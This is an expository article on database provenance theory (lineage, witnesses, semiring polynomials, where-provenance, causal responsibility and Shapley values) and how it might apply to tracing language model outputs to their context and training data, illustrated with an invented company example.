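# Database Provenance and the Tracing of Language Model Outputs to Training Data and Context

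## Three questions about where a model's output came from

The provenance of a piece of data is an account of where it came from. Database researchers use the word more narrowly. For them, the provenance of a row in a query result is the set of input rows that produced it, or some richer description of how they did so. The topic grew partly out of a practical problem that Buneman and Tan recalled in *Data Provenance* (2018). They had worked with biologists on the Human Genome Project, who built databases by copying from other databases and correcting them by hand, and who were losing track of where their data had come from. The biologists needed a simple explanation of one item, extracted from a complicated history of queries and edits. Database theorists wrote definitions to meet that need, which Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan surveyed in *Provenance in Databases* (2009) under why-, how- and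 where-provenance.

People now want the same thing from language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. When a chatbot states a fact, a reader wants to know which document it came from. The database definitions work because a query is a short program with a known meaning. A neural network has nothing comparable to inspect, and Buneman and Tan named this opacity as a major difference between database provenance and attempts to explain machine-learning models. So it is not obvious how much of the theory applies to language models, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants to trace.

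### Tables, models and retrieval

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row records one fact or one object, and each column holds one kind of value, such as a name or a city. A query, usually written in SQL, takes tables as input and computes a new table from them. It might join two tables by matching rows that share a value, then keep only the columns the user wants.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write an answer, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. During training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting a large body of text, called the training data. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains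 15 trillion tokens, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of language models' data. The context is the text that a user or a piece of software gives the model after training, including the question itself. It affects the probabilities, but the weights normally stay fixed.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, warn against picturing a model's weights as a database, because the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, not records. Sometimes those relationships are strong enough that a user can extract a passage of a training document word for word, or nearly so. Researchers call this memorization. Even then, no weight contains a pointer to the document.

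A model whose context contains only a question has to answer from its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches the web or the user's files for documents that match the question and places them in the context. The model can then cite, which means linking a statement to one of the retrieved documents. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) describes how this works in Anthropic's Claude. The system splits the retrieved material into chunks and gives each chunk an identifier. The model includes the identifiers of chunks that support its claims in its answer, and the reader sees these identifiers as footnotes with links.

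### One small example

Suppose someone wants to know where the company that Mara Lind founded is based. Lind and her company, Orrin Labs, are inventions. Three source items bear on the question, a source item being any single unit of input whose contribution is in doubt. Here they are as database rows and as sentences:

| Item | As a row | As a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| f | Founders: (Mara Lind, Orrin Labs) | Mara Lind founded Orrin Labs. |
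| r | Offices: (Orrin Labs, Tromsø, registry) | The company registry lists Orrin Labs as based in Tromsø. |
| p | Offices: (Orrin Labs, Tromsø, press) | A press report describes Orrin Labs as based in Tromsø. |

For the rows, the question becomes a query:

```
SELECT DISTINCT o.city
FROM Founders a, Offices o
WHERE a.founder = 'Mara Lind'
  AND a.company = o.company
```

The query joins Lind's row in Founders to the rows in Offices with the same company, keeps the city, and merges duplicates because it includes the word DISTINCT. The result is one row, Tromsø. Producing this row requires f and either r or p. Cheney and colleagues give a similar example, in which a search for firms that offer boat tours returns a travel agency that runs two, either of which would have put it on the list.

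For the sentences, a language model takes the place of the query, and three different questions arise.

*Which context produced this answer?* Suppose the model has the sentences f, r and p in its context and answers "Tromsø". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this problem context attribution, which means working out which pieces of the supplied text, if any, caused the model to make a given statement. There may be none, because a model can also answer from its weights without using the supplied text.

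*Does this citation name a source the model used?* Now the answer has a footnote citing p. The footnote may fully support the claim that Orrin Labs is in Tromsø even if the model's answer came entirely from r, because a source can support a statement without having helped to cause it.

*Which training examples shaped this behaviour?* The same sentences could instead have been in the model's training documents and absent from the context. A user asks only the question, and the model still answers "Tromsø". The source items f, r and p are now part of a collection of perhaps billions of documents, and they influence the answer through the model's weights. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how the answer depends on such items.

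### The output as a function of what is present

These questions share a mathematical form. In each case, we vary only the source items and keep the rest of the computation fixed, whether that is the query, the model and wording, or the training procedure. For any selection S of the source items, F(S) is the output when only the items in S are present. With n items there are 2ⁿ selections, so f, r and p give eight. For the query, F(S) is Tromsø when S is {f, r}, {f, p} or {f, r, p}, and is empty in the other five cases. The answer therefore appears exactly when *f and (r or p)* holds.

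Even in this tiny function, removing sources one at a time identifies only f, because the answer disappears without f but remains when only r or only p is removed. Yet r and p can hardly both be irrelevant, since removing both eliminates the answer.

In the lecture slides *Provenance Models*, Glavic (2024) defines provenance for a computation C that turns a set of inputs I into a set of outputs. The provenance of one output is the subset of I that contributed to it. Even without seeing inside C, one can vary its inputs and observe the outputs. Glavic develops the idea with database queries but notes that it applies to any computation on sets of elements, which allows it to be extended to language models.

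Several groups have gone through it, with different choices of output. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, write the answer of a model L to a question Q about a text T as L(T, Q), and then put the same question to the same model with only some of the sentences of T. They count two answers as equal if they mean the same, so that "2012" matches "year 2012". Cohen-Wang and colleagues track a probability instead. They code each selection as a vector v with a 1 for every source they keep and a 0 for every source they drop, and define

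f(v) = p(R | the context reduced according to v, Q),

the probability that the model would generate its original response R from what is left. (This f is their function, not the founder item.) A row is either in a query result or not, whereas a model's response can become somewhat less likely, and the probability registers the change.

For training data, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the function F as the result of training a model on a subset S′ of the training set and then evaluating it on a fixed input x. Each value of F therefore requires a full training run. Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 models, each on a random half of a set of 50,000 pictures, because the models were small image classifiers that took about 17 seconds each to train on one graphics processor. Nobody will do that with a frontier language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*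 puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is roughly what it would cost to compute F for one subset. Much of the research on training data therefore consists of ways to estimate F without retraining the model.

The common form leaves out some differences that matter later. Rows in a table have no order, so deleting one leaves the others as they were, but deleting a sentence changes the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut the words out and note that a placeholder could replace them. Someone also has to choose the size of an item, such as a document, a sentence or a single word. Training usually starts from random numbers, so the same subset can produce models that behave differently. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the outcome as a random variable that is a property of the training procedure rather than of any one model.

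F does not fully determine provenance either. Two queries can return the same result on every database and still have different provenance under some of the definitions that Cheney and colleagues survey, because those definitions depend on how the query is written. It is unclear what "how the query is written" would mean for a language model.

A model's F need not match the query's. A model given only r and asked where the company Lind founded is based may well answer "Tromsø", since r mentions only one company. In that case {r} is enough, even though the inference would be poor, because provenance concerns what a computation actually did.

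### Records and dependence

Much writing on AI and "data provenance" is about the history of datasets rather than the origins of a model's output. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces a web standard for exchanging provenance information, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. In this sense, a dataset's provenance is a record of who compiled it, from which websites, under what licence and with what filtering. Hohensinner and colleagues point to an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by Longpre and co-workers, which examined each dataset's origin and licence terms and often found the licence unspecified.

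The other sense is dependence, meaning which inputs a particular output relied on. Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, in *A survey on provenance*, place the two senses at opposite ends of a scale. The general end covers any information about how a product came to be, including the supply chains behind the horse meat found in European beef products in 2013. The specific end covers provenance for individual data items, which typically requires operations with precisely defined meanings. They call the transition a gradient. Buneman and Tan think the usual labels, "coarse-grained" and "fine-grained", do more harm than good.

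For language models, though, the gap is wide in practice. A developer might have a complete file on the press report p, with the newspaper's name, the download date and the terms of use, and still not know whether any answer about Orrin Labs depended on it. Knowing F for every selection would not show whether the developer had permission to use p. A scheme to pay the newspaper for its contribution would need both kinds of information. The three questions about Lind's company are all about dependence.

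The word "lineage" causes particular confusion because it has two meanings. Hohensinner and colleagues use it for the history of a dataset's changes over time, but in database theory the lineage of an output is the set of all source items that contributed to it.

### What people want it for

The most straightforward use of provenance is checking a model's answer. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A model was given a 35-page document, had to extract the names of the officers involved, and returned a single name. To verify such an answer, the journalists often read the whole document. An engineer on the project tried searching for keywords such as "Officer" and "Captain", which cut the reading time sevenfold but flagged many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. The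 few sentences that led the model to the name would be a much better place to start.

Authors want credit, and sometimes payment. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, add that users also have a stake, because they may plagiarise a source without knowing it. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution. Not every output needs attribution, and Wührl and colleagues give "grass is green" as an example. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release of August 2026, reports that researchers at MIT found that for image generators trained on large datasets, the question of whose work went into a picture may often have no answer.

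Other people want their data removed from a model. European data protection law includes a "right to be forgotten", but Hohensinner and colleagues report that no general method yet exists for erasing someone's data from a trained model. Retraining without a document prevents an output only if the model could not have learned it from another source. If Lind had the registry entry r removed from the training data, a retrained model could still output Tromsø because of the press report p.

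## Lineage, why-, how- and where-provenance in relational databases

One can delete the registry row r and rerun the query to see whether Tromsø stays in the result. Database theory also provides a way to calculate this from the query. Along with the result, the system computes an expression, here *fr + fp*, that shows whether Tromsø appears for each of the eight possible selections of f, r and p.

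Such expressions date from 2007. Earlier definitions keep less detail but are often all that a user needs. All of them apply to queries in positive relational algebra, which consists of joins and four other operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection keeps only some columns, union pools the rows of two tables, and renaming changes the name of a column. These queries are monotone, meaning that adding source items never removes an output. Negation ("companies with no office in Oslo") and aggregates such as averages require extensions.

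The question about Lind takes three steps. The join pairs Lind's row in Founders with each Offices row for Orrin Labs:

| Joined row | Source items |
|---|---|
| Mara Lind, Orrin Labs, Tromsø, registry | f, r |
| Mara Lind, Orrin Labs, Tromsø, press | f, p |

The selection keeps both rows, since both have Mara Lind as the founder. The projection drops every column except the city. That leaves Tromsø twice, and DISTINCT merges the two copies.

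### Lineage

One of the early formal definitions of lineage came from work on data warehouses, which collect data from many sources into tables for analysts. An analyst who sees a surprising row wants to find the source rows behind it. *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (Cui and Widom, 2000) gives the example of a report on promising industries, which draws on tables of share prices, earnings and share purchases. The lineage of the row "computer" consists of the rows for one company's share price and earnings and for two purchases of its shares. Another computer company is in the same tables, but its rows are not in the lineage.

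Their definition starts with a single operation. Suppose Op takes tables T₁, …, Tₘ and its output includes a row t. The lineage of t consists of the largest subsets T₁\*, …, Tₘ\* of those tables that meet two conditions:

- Op(T₁\*, …, Tₘ\*) = {t}, so the subsets produce t and nothing else.
- For every row u in any Tᵢ\*, Op(T₁\*, …, {u}, …, Tₘ\*) is not empty. Here u stands in for the whole of Tᵢ\*, which keeps out rows that contribute nothing.

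For a query with several operations, one works backwards from t. A source row contributes to t if it contributes to an intermediate row that contributes to t.

The last operation in the example is the projection. Either joined row alone would give Tromsø, but the definition requires the largest subset, so both are included. The join produced one of these rows from f and r and the other from f and p, so the lineage of Tromsø is {f, r, p}.

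This answer is compact, but it leaves out how the items combine. A stricter query that returns a city only if the registry and the press agree on it would also have the lineage {f, r, p} for Tromsø. Yet deleting p would remove Tromsø from the strict query's result but not from the original's.

### Witnesses and why-provenance

A witness is a set of source items that is enough by itself to produce the output. In symbols, a subset J of the database is a witness for the row t under the query Q if t is in Q(J). Tromsø has three witnesses, {f, r}, {f, p} and {f, r, p}, the three selections S for which F(S) is Tromsø.

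The number of witnesses grows quickly, because adding an irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness. If the database had 20 more rows about other companies, Tromsø would have 3 × 2²⁰ witnesses, more than three million. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, avoided this by taking what they call a "syntactic approach", in which the text of the query determines a much smaller collection. This collection is the why-provenance. Cheney and colleagues restate the definition for relational queries as a set of rules:

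- A source row r starts with the collection {{r}}.
- Selection and renaming leave a row's collection alone.
- When a projection or union merges several rows into one, the new row gets all their witnesses.
- A join unites every witness of one row with every witness of the other.

For Tromsø, the join turns {{f}} and {{r}} into {{f, r}}, and {{f}} and {{p}} into {{f, p}}. The projection merges the two joined rows, so the why-provenance is {{f, r}, {f, p}}. The set {f, r, p} does not appear, because the query uses one row from each table at a time. Under the strict query, the why-provenance would be {{f, r, p}}, so why-provenance distinguishes the two queries.

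The why-provenance determines the full set of witnesses, so leaving out the other three million loses no information. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains a member of the why-provenance. Conversely, any set of rows that contains such a member is a witness, because the query is monotone.

A minimal witness is a witness that contains no smaller witness. Both {f, r} and {f, p} are minimal. Removing Tromsø from the result requires deleting at least one row from every minimal witness, so deleting f is enough, as is deleting both r and p. On a larger database the choice can be difficult, because deleting f might also remove rows from the result that the user wants to keep. Cheney and colleagues report that finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projections or unions, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

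### Semirings: multiplying and adding labels

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that several groups had been doing nearly the same calculation for different purposes. Some attached a logical condition to each row to handle databases with missing information. Others attached a probabilistic event, a count of duplicates, or a set of contributing rows. Every version had one rule for rows that a query uses together and another for rows that it merges. Green and colleagues replaced the first rule with multiplication and the second with addition.

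Each source item first gets a source label, a variable that stands for it in the calculation. The labels here are simply f, r and p. The label 0 marks a row that is absent, and 1 marks a row that is present without needing any source item. The operations then treat labels as follows:

- A join multiplies the labels of the two rows it combines.
- A union adds the labels that the same row has in the two tables.
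- A projection adds the labels of all rows that become identical.
- A selection multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails.
- Renaming leaves labels alone.

In the example, the join gives the labels f·r and f·p. The selection multiplies both by 1. The projection merges the two rows and adds their labels, so Tromsø ends up with

*fr + fp*.

This polynomial is the how-provenance of Tromsø. Green and colleagues proposed the name "how-provenance" in a footnote. The polynomial has one term for each derivation of Tromsø, one from f and r together and the other from f and p together. In general, an exponent is the number of times a derivation uses an item, and a coefficient is the number of derivations that use the same items the same number of times. The strict query would give *frp*.

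The labels should obey the rules of ordinary algebra because users expect equivalent query plans to be interchangeable. Suppose the company kept its registry entries and press reports in two separate tables with the columns company and city. A database system could unite the two tables, merging the two identical rows into one labelled *r + p*, and then join the result to Founders, which gives *f(r + p)*. It could also join each table to Founders separately and unite the results, which gives *fr + fp*. The two labels are equal only if multiplication distributes over addition.

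Green and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let the labels come from any set K with an addition, a multiplication and two distinct elements 0 and 1. Database researchers expect certain identities to hold:

- Union is associative and commutative, and uniting a table with an empty one changes nothing.
- Join is associative and commutative, and it distributes over union.
- Projections and selections commute with each other and with unions and joins, wherever the exchange makes sense.
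- A selection that accepts every row returns the whole table, and one that rejects every row returns an empty table.

These identities hold for labelled tables if and only if K is a commutative semiring. This means that addition and multiplication are associative and commutative, with neutral elements 0 and 1 respectively, that multiplication distributes over addition, and that 0·a = 0 for every a. Subtraction is not required, so the whole numbers from 0 upwards are a commutative semiring.

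Under two familiar identities, taking the union or join of a table with itself gives the same table back. Green and colleagues left these identities off the list because they fail when a table can contain duplicates. The omission matters when someone rewrites a query.

### One polynomial, several questions

Another result explains why polynomials are worth the trouble. Take any commutative semiring K and any assignment v of elements of K to the source labels. There is exactly one way to extend v to all polynomials that respects both operations, which is to substitute the values and calculate. Call this Evalᵥ. If R is a table whose rows carry the values and R̄ is the same table with plain labels, then for every positive query q,

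q(R) = Evalᵥ(q(R̄)).

In other words, one can run the query once on labels and decide afterwards what the labels should mean. Here are four uses of *fr + fp*, with made-up values:

| Question | Addition and multiplication become | Values for f, r, p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Tromsø survive the deletion of r? | "or" and "and" | true, false, true | true |
| How often would it appear without DISTINCT? | ordinary + and × | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
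| What clearance does a reader need? | minimum and maximum | unclassified, restricted, secret | restricted |
| How probable is it? | union and intersection of events | events with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.81 |

The deletion question is the most useful here. Setting the label of every deleted item to false and every other label to true gives the right outcome for all eight selections, so the polynomial is a formula for F, and we don't need to rerun the query. Trust works the same way, with "trusted" in place of "true". Cheney and colleagues describe ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that uses provenance expressions to filter out updates from sources a user does not trust.

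The clearance example follows *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024), which describes ProvSQL, a system that adds provenance to the PostgreSQL database. An answer that uses several rows together requires the highest clearance among them. If several combinations of rows give the same answer, the reader needs only the lowest clearance required by any of them. Senellart's query checks whether an intelligence agency has two employees in the same city. Someone with "restricted" clearance is allowed to know the answer because the agency has an unclassified director and a restricted janitor in New York, even though its other pairs of colleagues require higher clearance.

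Probabilities can't be substituted directly into *fr + fp*, because that gives 0.72 + 0.45 = 1.17, which is greater than 1. The two terms share f and can both be true, so adding them counts some cases twice. The labels have to stand for events until the final calculation. If the events are independent, the probability of "r or p" is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and multiplying by 0.9 for f gives 0.81.

### What the coarser notions lose

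Green and colleagues use a small example to show what information is lost when only lineage is kept. The relevant rows of their table are r = (d, b, e) and s = (f, g, e). The query pairs rows that agree in the middle column, and also pairs rows that agree in the last column. A row may pair with itself. For each pair, the query outputs the first value of one row and the last value of the other.

The output (f, e) arises in three ways. Row s pairs with itself through the middle column and through the last column, and it pairs with r through the last column. Its how-provenance is therefore 2s² + rs. By the same reasoning, (d, e) has how-provenance 2r² + rs.

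Both outputs have the lineage {r, s}. If r turns out to be wrong, setting it to 0 leaves 2s² for (f, e) and 0 for (d, e). Only (d, e) has to be withdrawn, but a user who had stored only the lineage could not tell which output that was.

Why-provenance does separate them, as {{s}, {r, s}} and {{r}, {r, s}}, but it loses the counts. If the table contained five copies of r and one of s, the polynomials would give 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 copies of (d, e) and 2 + 5 = 7 copies of (f, e). The witnesses have no exponents or coefficients, so they are not enough to calculate these numbers.

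Cheney and colleagues proved that each coarser notion can be obtained by evaluating the polynomial. Replacing each label r with {{r}}, and using the rules for witnesses as addition and multiplication, gives the why-provenance. The union of all the witnesses is then the lineage, and discarding every witness that contains a smaller one leaves the minimal witnesses. In general, none of these steps can be reversed. To fit lineage into the algebra, Cheney and colleagues use a separate value for rows that are not in the result. If the empty set represented those rows and union served as multiplication, 0·a would equal a instead of 0.

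Papers use these terms differently. In 2007, Green and colleagues used "why-provenance" for the set of all contributing rows, which Cheney and colleagues call lineage in their survey two years later. Here, as in the survey, why-provenance means a collection of witnesses. In the Trio system, "lineage" consists of logical formulas such as (f and r) or (f and p), and Cheney and colleagues classify it as a form of how-provenance.

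Results of recursive queries, which apply rules to their own results, can have infinitely many derivations. Suppose a query finds all reachable places by starting from a table of direct connections and joining known routes end to end. If a row labelled s connects a place to itself, the route from that place to itself has the provenance s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + …, because the route can go round the loop any number of times and those trips can be joined in different orders. Green and colleagues handle this by replacing polynomials with infinite series.

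### Where-provenance

Where-provenance concerns a single value, whereas the notions so far concern whole rows. It is the set of input locations from which the query copied that value. A location is one cell, identified by its table, row and column. The where-provenance of "Tromsø" consists of the city cells of r and p.

Row f is absent from the where-provenance, although the query would return no answer without it. The query uses f to find the right company but copies nothing from it into the output. However, Cheney and colleagues prove that every cell in the where-provenance belongs to a row in the lineage.

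Cheney and colleagues show that where-provenance cannot be computed by evaluating the polynomial. Take a table with one row, labeled t, whose columns A and B both contain 1. One query returns the table unchanged, and another swaps the names of the two columns. Both return the same row with the same label t, because renaming does not affect labels. But the 1 in the output's column A comes from the input's column A under the first query and from column B under the second, and no calculation on row labels could recover that difference. A system therefore has to track cells separately. According to *Where-Provenance*, a page of ProvSQL's documentation, ProvSQL does this by adding two kinds of step, one for projections and one for equality conditions, to the expressions it already stores.

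One practical use is to carry comments along with data. If a curator notes on the city cell of p that the newspaper has since printed a correction, a system called DBNotes can copy the note to "Tromsø" in the result. Under its default rule, DBNotes would not copy a note on f to the city.

### Recording provenance or reconstructing it

A system can calculate provenance eagerly or lazily. Eager systems change the query so that it carries provenance through to the result. This takes extra time and storage for every query, including the many whose provenance nobody will ask about, but the provenance remains available even if the source tables disappear. Lazy systems run the query as usual and work out the provenance only when someone asks. This adds no overhead to ordinary queries, but it requires the source data to still exist.

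Cui and Widom's method for lineage is lazy. To trace Tromsø, it runs a second query, which keeps the conditions of the original, adds the output value as another condition, and does not drop any columns:

```
SELECT a.*, o.*
FROM Founders a, Offices o
WHERE a.founder = 'Mara Lind'
  AND a.company = o.company
  AND o.city = 'Tromsø'
```

The result is the two joined rows from the start of the example. Splitting them back into their original tables gives f from Founders, and r and p from Offices. In a real warehouse, the sources may be slow to reach, may take a lot of resources to copy from, or may no longer match the warehouse when someone asks for a row's lineage. Cui and Widom therefore also studied which extra tables to store in advance, which makes their approach partly eager.

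ProvSQL computes provenance eagerly by rewriting each query so that the result has an extra provenance column. The rewritten query calls one function where rows join and another where duplicates merge. The resulting polynomials can become very large when expanded. A product of 20 factors such as (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)… has 40 labels in factored form but more than a million terms in expanded form. ProvSQL avoids the expansion by storing a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in which different expressions can share parts. Senellart's group first stored the circuit in a database table, which turned every query into a batch of updates, and then in shared memory, which was limited and did not persist. The group now keeps it in files on disk that the system accesses as if they were memory.

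The choice between eager and lazy methods can affect the answer as well as the resources used, because a lazy method that looks for sources consistent with an output can find one that did not produce it. Cheney and colleagues compare ORCHESTRA, which is eager, with SPIDER, which is lazy. In their example, two rules fill a table T. One copies every row of a table R into T. The other requires that for every row (x, y) of a table S, T has some row that starts with x. If R contains (1, 2) and S contains (1, 3), a valid T might contain only (1, 2). SPIDER gives two explanations for this row, one from R and one from S, because the row satisfies both rules. But carrying out the rule for S would have produced a 1 followed by a placeholder, never a 2, so ORCHESTRA gives only the explanation from R. Cheney and colleagues call the one from S arguably "spurious".

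### When an equivalent query has different provenance

Cui and Widom's system rewrites the query into a standard form before it traces a row. Database systems routinely rewrite queries because an equivalent version (one that returns the same result on every database) may run much faster. Rewriting can change lineage, as Cheney and colleagues show, but only if the query uses a table more than once.

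Their example has a table R with columns A and B and three rows: t = (1, 2), t′ = (1, 3) and t″ = (4, 2). The query Q returns every row of R. The query Q′ returns every row of R for which R contains a row with the same value in column A. The extra condition is pointless, since each row matches itself, so Q and Q′ always return the same thing. Here is the provenance of the output row (1, 2):

| | Under Q | Under Q′ |
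|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {t} | {t, t′} |
| Why-provenance | {{t}} | {{t}, {t, t′}} |
| How-provenance | t | t² + t·t′ |
| Where-provenance of the value 1 | cell A of t | cell A of t and of t′ |
| Minimal witnesses | {{t}} | {{t}} |

Row t′ is in the provenance of the output row (1, 2) because Q′ joins R to itself, and the join pairs t with both itself and t′. Deleting t′ would not affect (1, 2).

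Equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses. Whether a set J is a witness depends only on whether the output row is in Q(J), and equivalent queries agree on Q(J) for every J. Glavic and Miller (2011), in *Reexamining Some Holy Grails of Data Provenance*, call this a black-box property because it depends only on the query's input and output. Cheney and colleagues show that the minimal members of the why-provenance are exactly the minimal witnesses, so one can find them from any of the equivalent queries by calculating its why-provenance and discarding any set that contains another.

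Green and colleagues' account of how-provenance leaves out the identity that a table joined with itself gives the same table, which is needed to rewrite Q′ as Q. If duplicates count, the two queries are not equivalent, because Q′ returns (1, 2) twice and Q returns it once. Glavic and Miller note that rewriting preserves how-provenance under this stricter notion of equivalence.

Some researchers have tried to make provenance independent of how a query is worded. *On provenance minimization* (2012) proves that when queries are equivalent if duplicates do not count, their provenance expressions always have a part in common, which it calls the core provenance. It also gives algorithms that find this part without running the query again. For where-provenance, DBNotes instead offers a setting that combines the locations from all equivalent queries. Glavic and Miller point out that a value's provenance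 then includes every cell in the same column with an equal value. The provenance of "Tromsø" would include the city cell of any other company in Offices based there, even though that company's row played no part in the answer.

Glavic and Miller doubt that provenance should always stay the same when a query is rewritten into an equivalent one. The best argument that it should is that the system may execute a plan quite unlike the query the user typed, so provenance based on the typed query may not describe what the machine did. They accept this but still think it reasonable to calculate provenance for the query as the user wrote it. Some sensitivity to rewriting seems right for a definition meant to describe how data moved through a query. Buneman and Tan give the example of a command that changes one value in a table and an equivalent query that builds the changed table from scratch. Both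 produce the same contents, but the command leaves all the other cells and rows in place, whereas the query creates a new table and a new row for the changed value. Someone investigating where the table came from would want to know which had happened.

### Without a query text

Suppose someone can run a query on any selection of rows but cannot see whether it is Q or Q′. Because the two queries always return the same output, that person cannot determine by experiment whether the how-provenance of (1, 2) is t or t² + t·t′, or whether t′ belongs to the lineage. They can determine that {t} is the only minimal witness.

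A person who can only vary a language model's sources and observe its answers is in the same position. They can learn F, which determines the witnesses and minimal witnesses but not the other notions, because those are defined by following each operation in a query. A model's weights do specify a calculation, but its steps operate on numbers rather than on source items, so the rules for joins and unions do not apply to it directly. Defining the how-provenance of a model's answer would first require deciding what counts as using two sources together and what counts as having an alternative.

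Buneman and Tan observe that, even for databases, a list of source rows fully explains an output only together with the query, because the query's conditions are the reason those rows matched. Minimal witnesses can be defined without the query's text, but the text makes them easy to find. Without it, given only F and n source items, the direct method is to try all 2ⁿ selections of those items.

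## Provenance when the computation is a black box

The eight values of F contain everything that anyone could learn from outputs alone about the sources for Lind's company. Turning those values into an account of where "Tromsø" came from is harder. Glavic separates white-box models of provenance, which use knowledge of how a computation works, from black-box models, which only run it on chosen inputs. Under either kind of model, the provenance should include every input that the output needed and leave out every irrelevant one. The registry entry r and the press report p are neither needed nor irrelevant, because either can replace the other.

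### Keeping sources and removing them

One experiment is to keep only some of the source items and check whether they are enough to produce the answer. This finds the witnesses, including the two minimal ones, {f, r} and {f, p}.

The opposite experiment, the deletion test, is to remove some source items and run the computation again to see whether the output changes. An item is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting that item alone makes the answer disappear. Only f qualifies. In an example from Glavic, a query lists the names in a table of students, and Peter is in the table three times because he studies three subjects. Deleting any one of his rows leaves "Peter" in the result, so that answer has no counterfactual cause.

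Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, dealt with this by adapting a definition of causation from Halpern and Pearl. An item i is an actual cause of an answer if there is a set Γ of other items, called a contingency, such that

- the answer survives the removal of Γ, and
- the answer disappears if i is then removed as well.

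The contingency for r is {p}, because the answer depends on r once p is removed. By the same argument, p is an actual cause with contingency {r}, and f is an actual cause with an empty contingency.

Meliou and colleagues prove that, for queries built from joins, selections and projections, the actual causes are exactly the items that belong to some minimal witness. Given a minimal witness that contains i, let Γ be everything outside it. Removing Γ leaves only the witness, which is just enough to produce the answer, so also removing i destroys the answer. Conversely, if removing Γ preserves the answer but removing both Γ and i destroys it, then every minimal witness left after removing Γ must contain i. The proof uses only F and the query's monotonicity.

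The set of actual causes is therefore the closest we can get to lineage when the computation is a black box, but it can be smaller than the lineage. For example, the row t′ in the previous section is in the lineage of (1, 2) under the roundabout query Q′, but it is in no minimal witness, so it is not an actual cause under either query.

The result also depends on which items the investigator treats as possible causes. Meliou and colleagues call these items endogenous, and call the items taken as given exogenous. If the registry entry r is exogenous, p is no longer a cause, because r has to stay and removing p never changes the answer while r is present. For a language model, the user's question would normally be exogenous.

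### Responsibility

Being an actual cause is a yes-or-no matter, and large queries can have hundreds of causes. Meliou and colleagues rank them by responsibility,

ρ(i) = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency for i),

with ρ(i) = 0 if i is not a cause. This gives f a responsibility of 1, and r and p a responsibility of 1/2 each.

In their example, a user queries a database for the genres of films by directors called Burton. The user has Tim Burton in mind and is surprised to see "Music" and "Musical" in the result. The lineage of those two genres has 137 rows, too many to read. When the causes of "Musical" are ranked by responsibility, four rows tie for first at 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton. These rows show that Tim Burton did make a musical and that the query was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's three films in the list,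 scores only 1/5, because the answer depends on it only after the other two directors and Humphrey's other two films are removed.

The same idea applies to missing answers. The candidate causes are rows that could have been in the database, and a contingency is a set of rows to add. If the database held only f, then r and p would each be a counterfactual cause of Tromsø's absence, since adding either one would make Tromsø an answer.

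### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Responsibility looks only at the smallest contingency. Other scores average over many selections. The best known comes from a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members, which Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, applied to database rows. Add the source items one at a time in random order. Whenever an item's arrival changes the output, that item gets the credit. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. Three items have six orders:

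| Order of arrival | Item that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| f, r, p | r |
| f, p, r | p |
| r, f, p | f |
| r, p, f | f |
| p, f, r | f |
| p, r, f | f |

So f has a Shapley value of 4/6 = 2/3, and r and p have 1/6 each. If F(S) is 1 when the answer appears and 0 when it does not, one can also write the value as a sum over the selections S that omit i:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ].

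The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the items in S arrive before i. Shapley proved that only this formula meets a short list of requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that relabelling the items does not change any item's share.

The Banzhaf value ignores the order in which items are added and gives every selection of the other items the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For f there are four selections of the other two items, and adding f completes the answer in three of them, so its value is 3/4. The values of r and p are 1/4 each. The three values add up to 5/4, so they are not shares of a whole. Livshits and colleagues showed that the Banzhaf value equals another score, the causal effect. The causal effect of i is the probability of the answer with i present minus its probability with i absent, when a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each of the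 other items.

*The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) shows how much these scores can differ, using a small network with three separate routes from a to b, of one, two and three links. All six links have responsibility 1/3, because the answer depends on any one of them only after a link is removed from each of the other two routes. The causal effect is about 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link of the two-link route and 0.09 for each link of the longest. Livshits and colleagues calculated the corresponding Shapley values as 35/60, 8/60 and 3/60. Most people would probably agree that the direct link matters most, but its responsibility is no higher than that of the other links.

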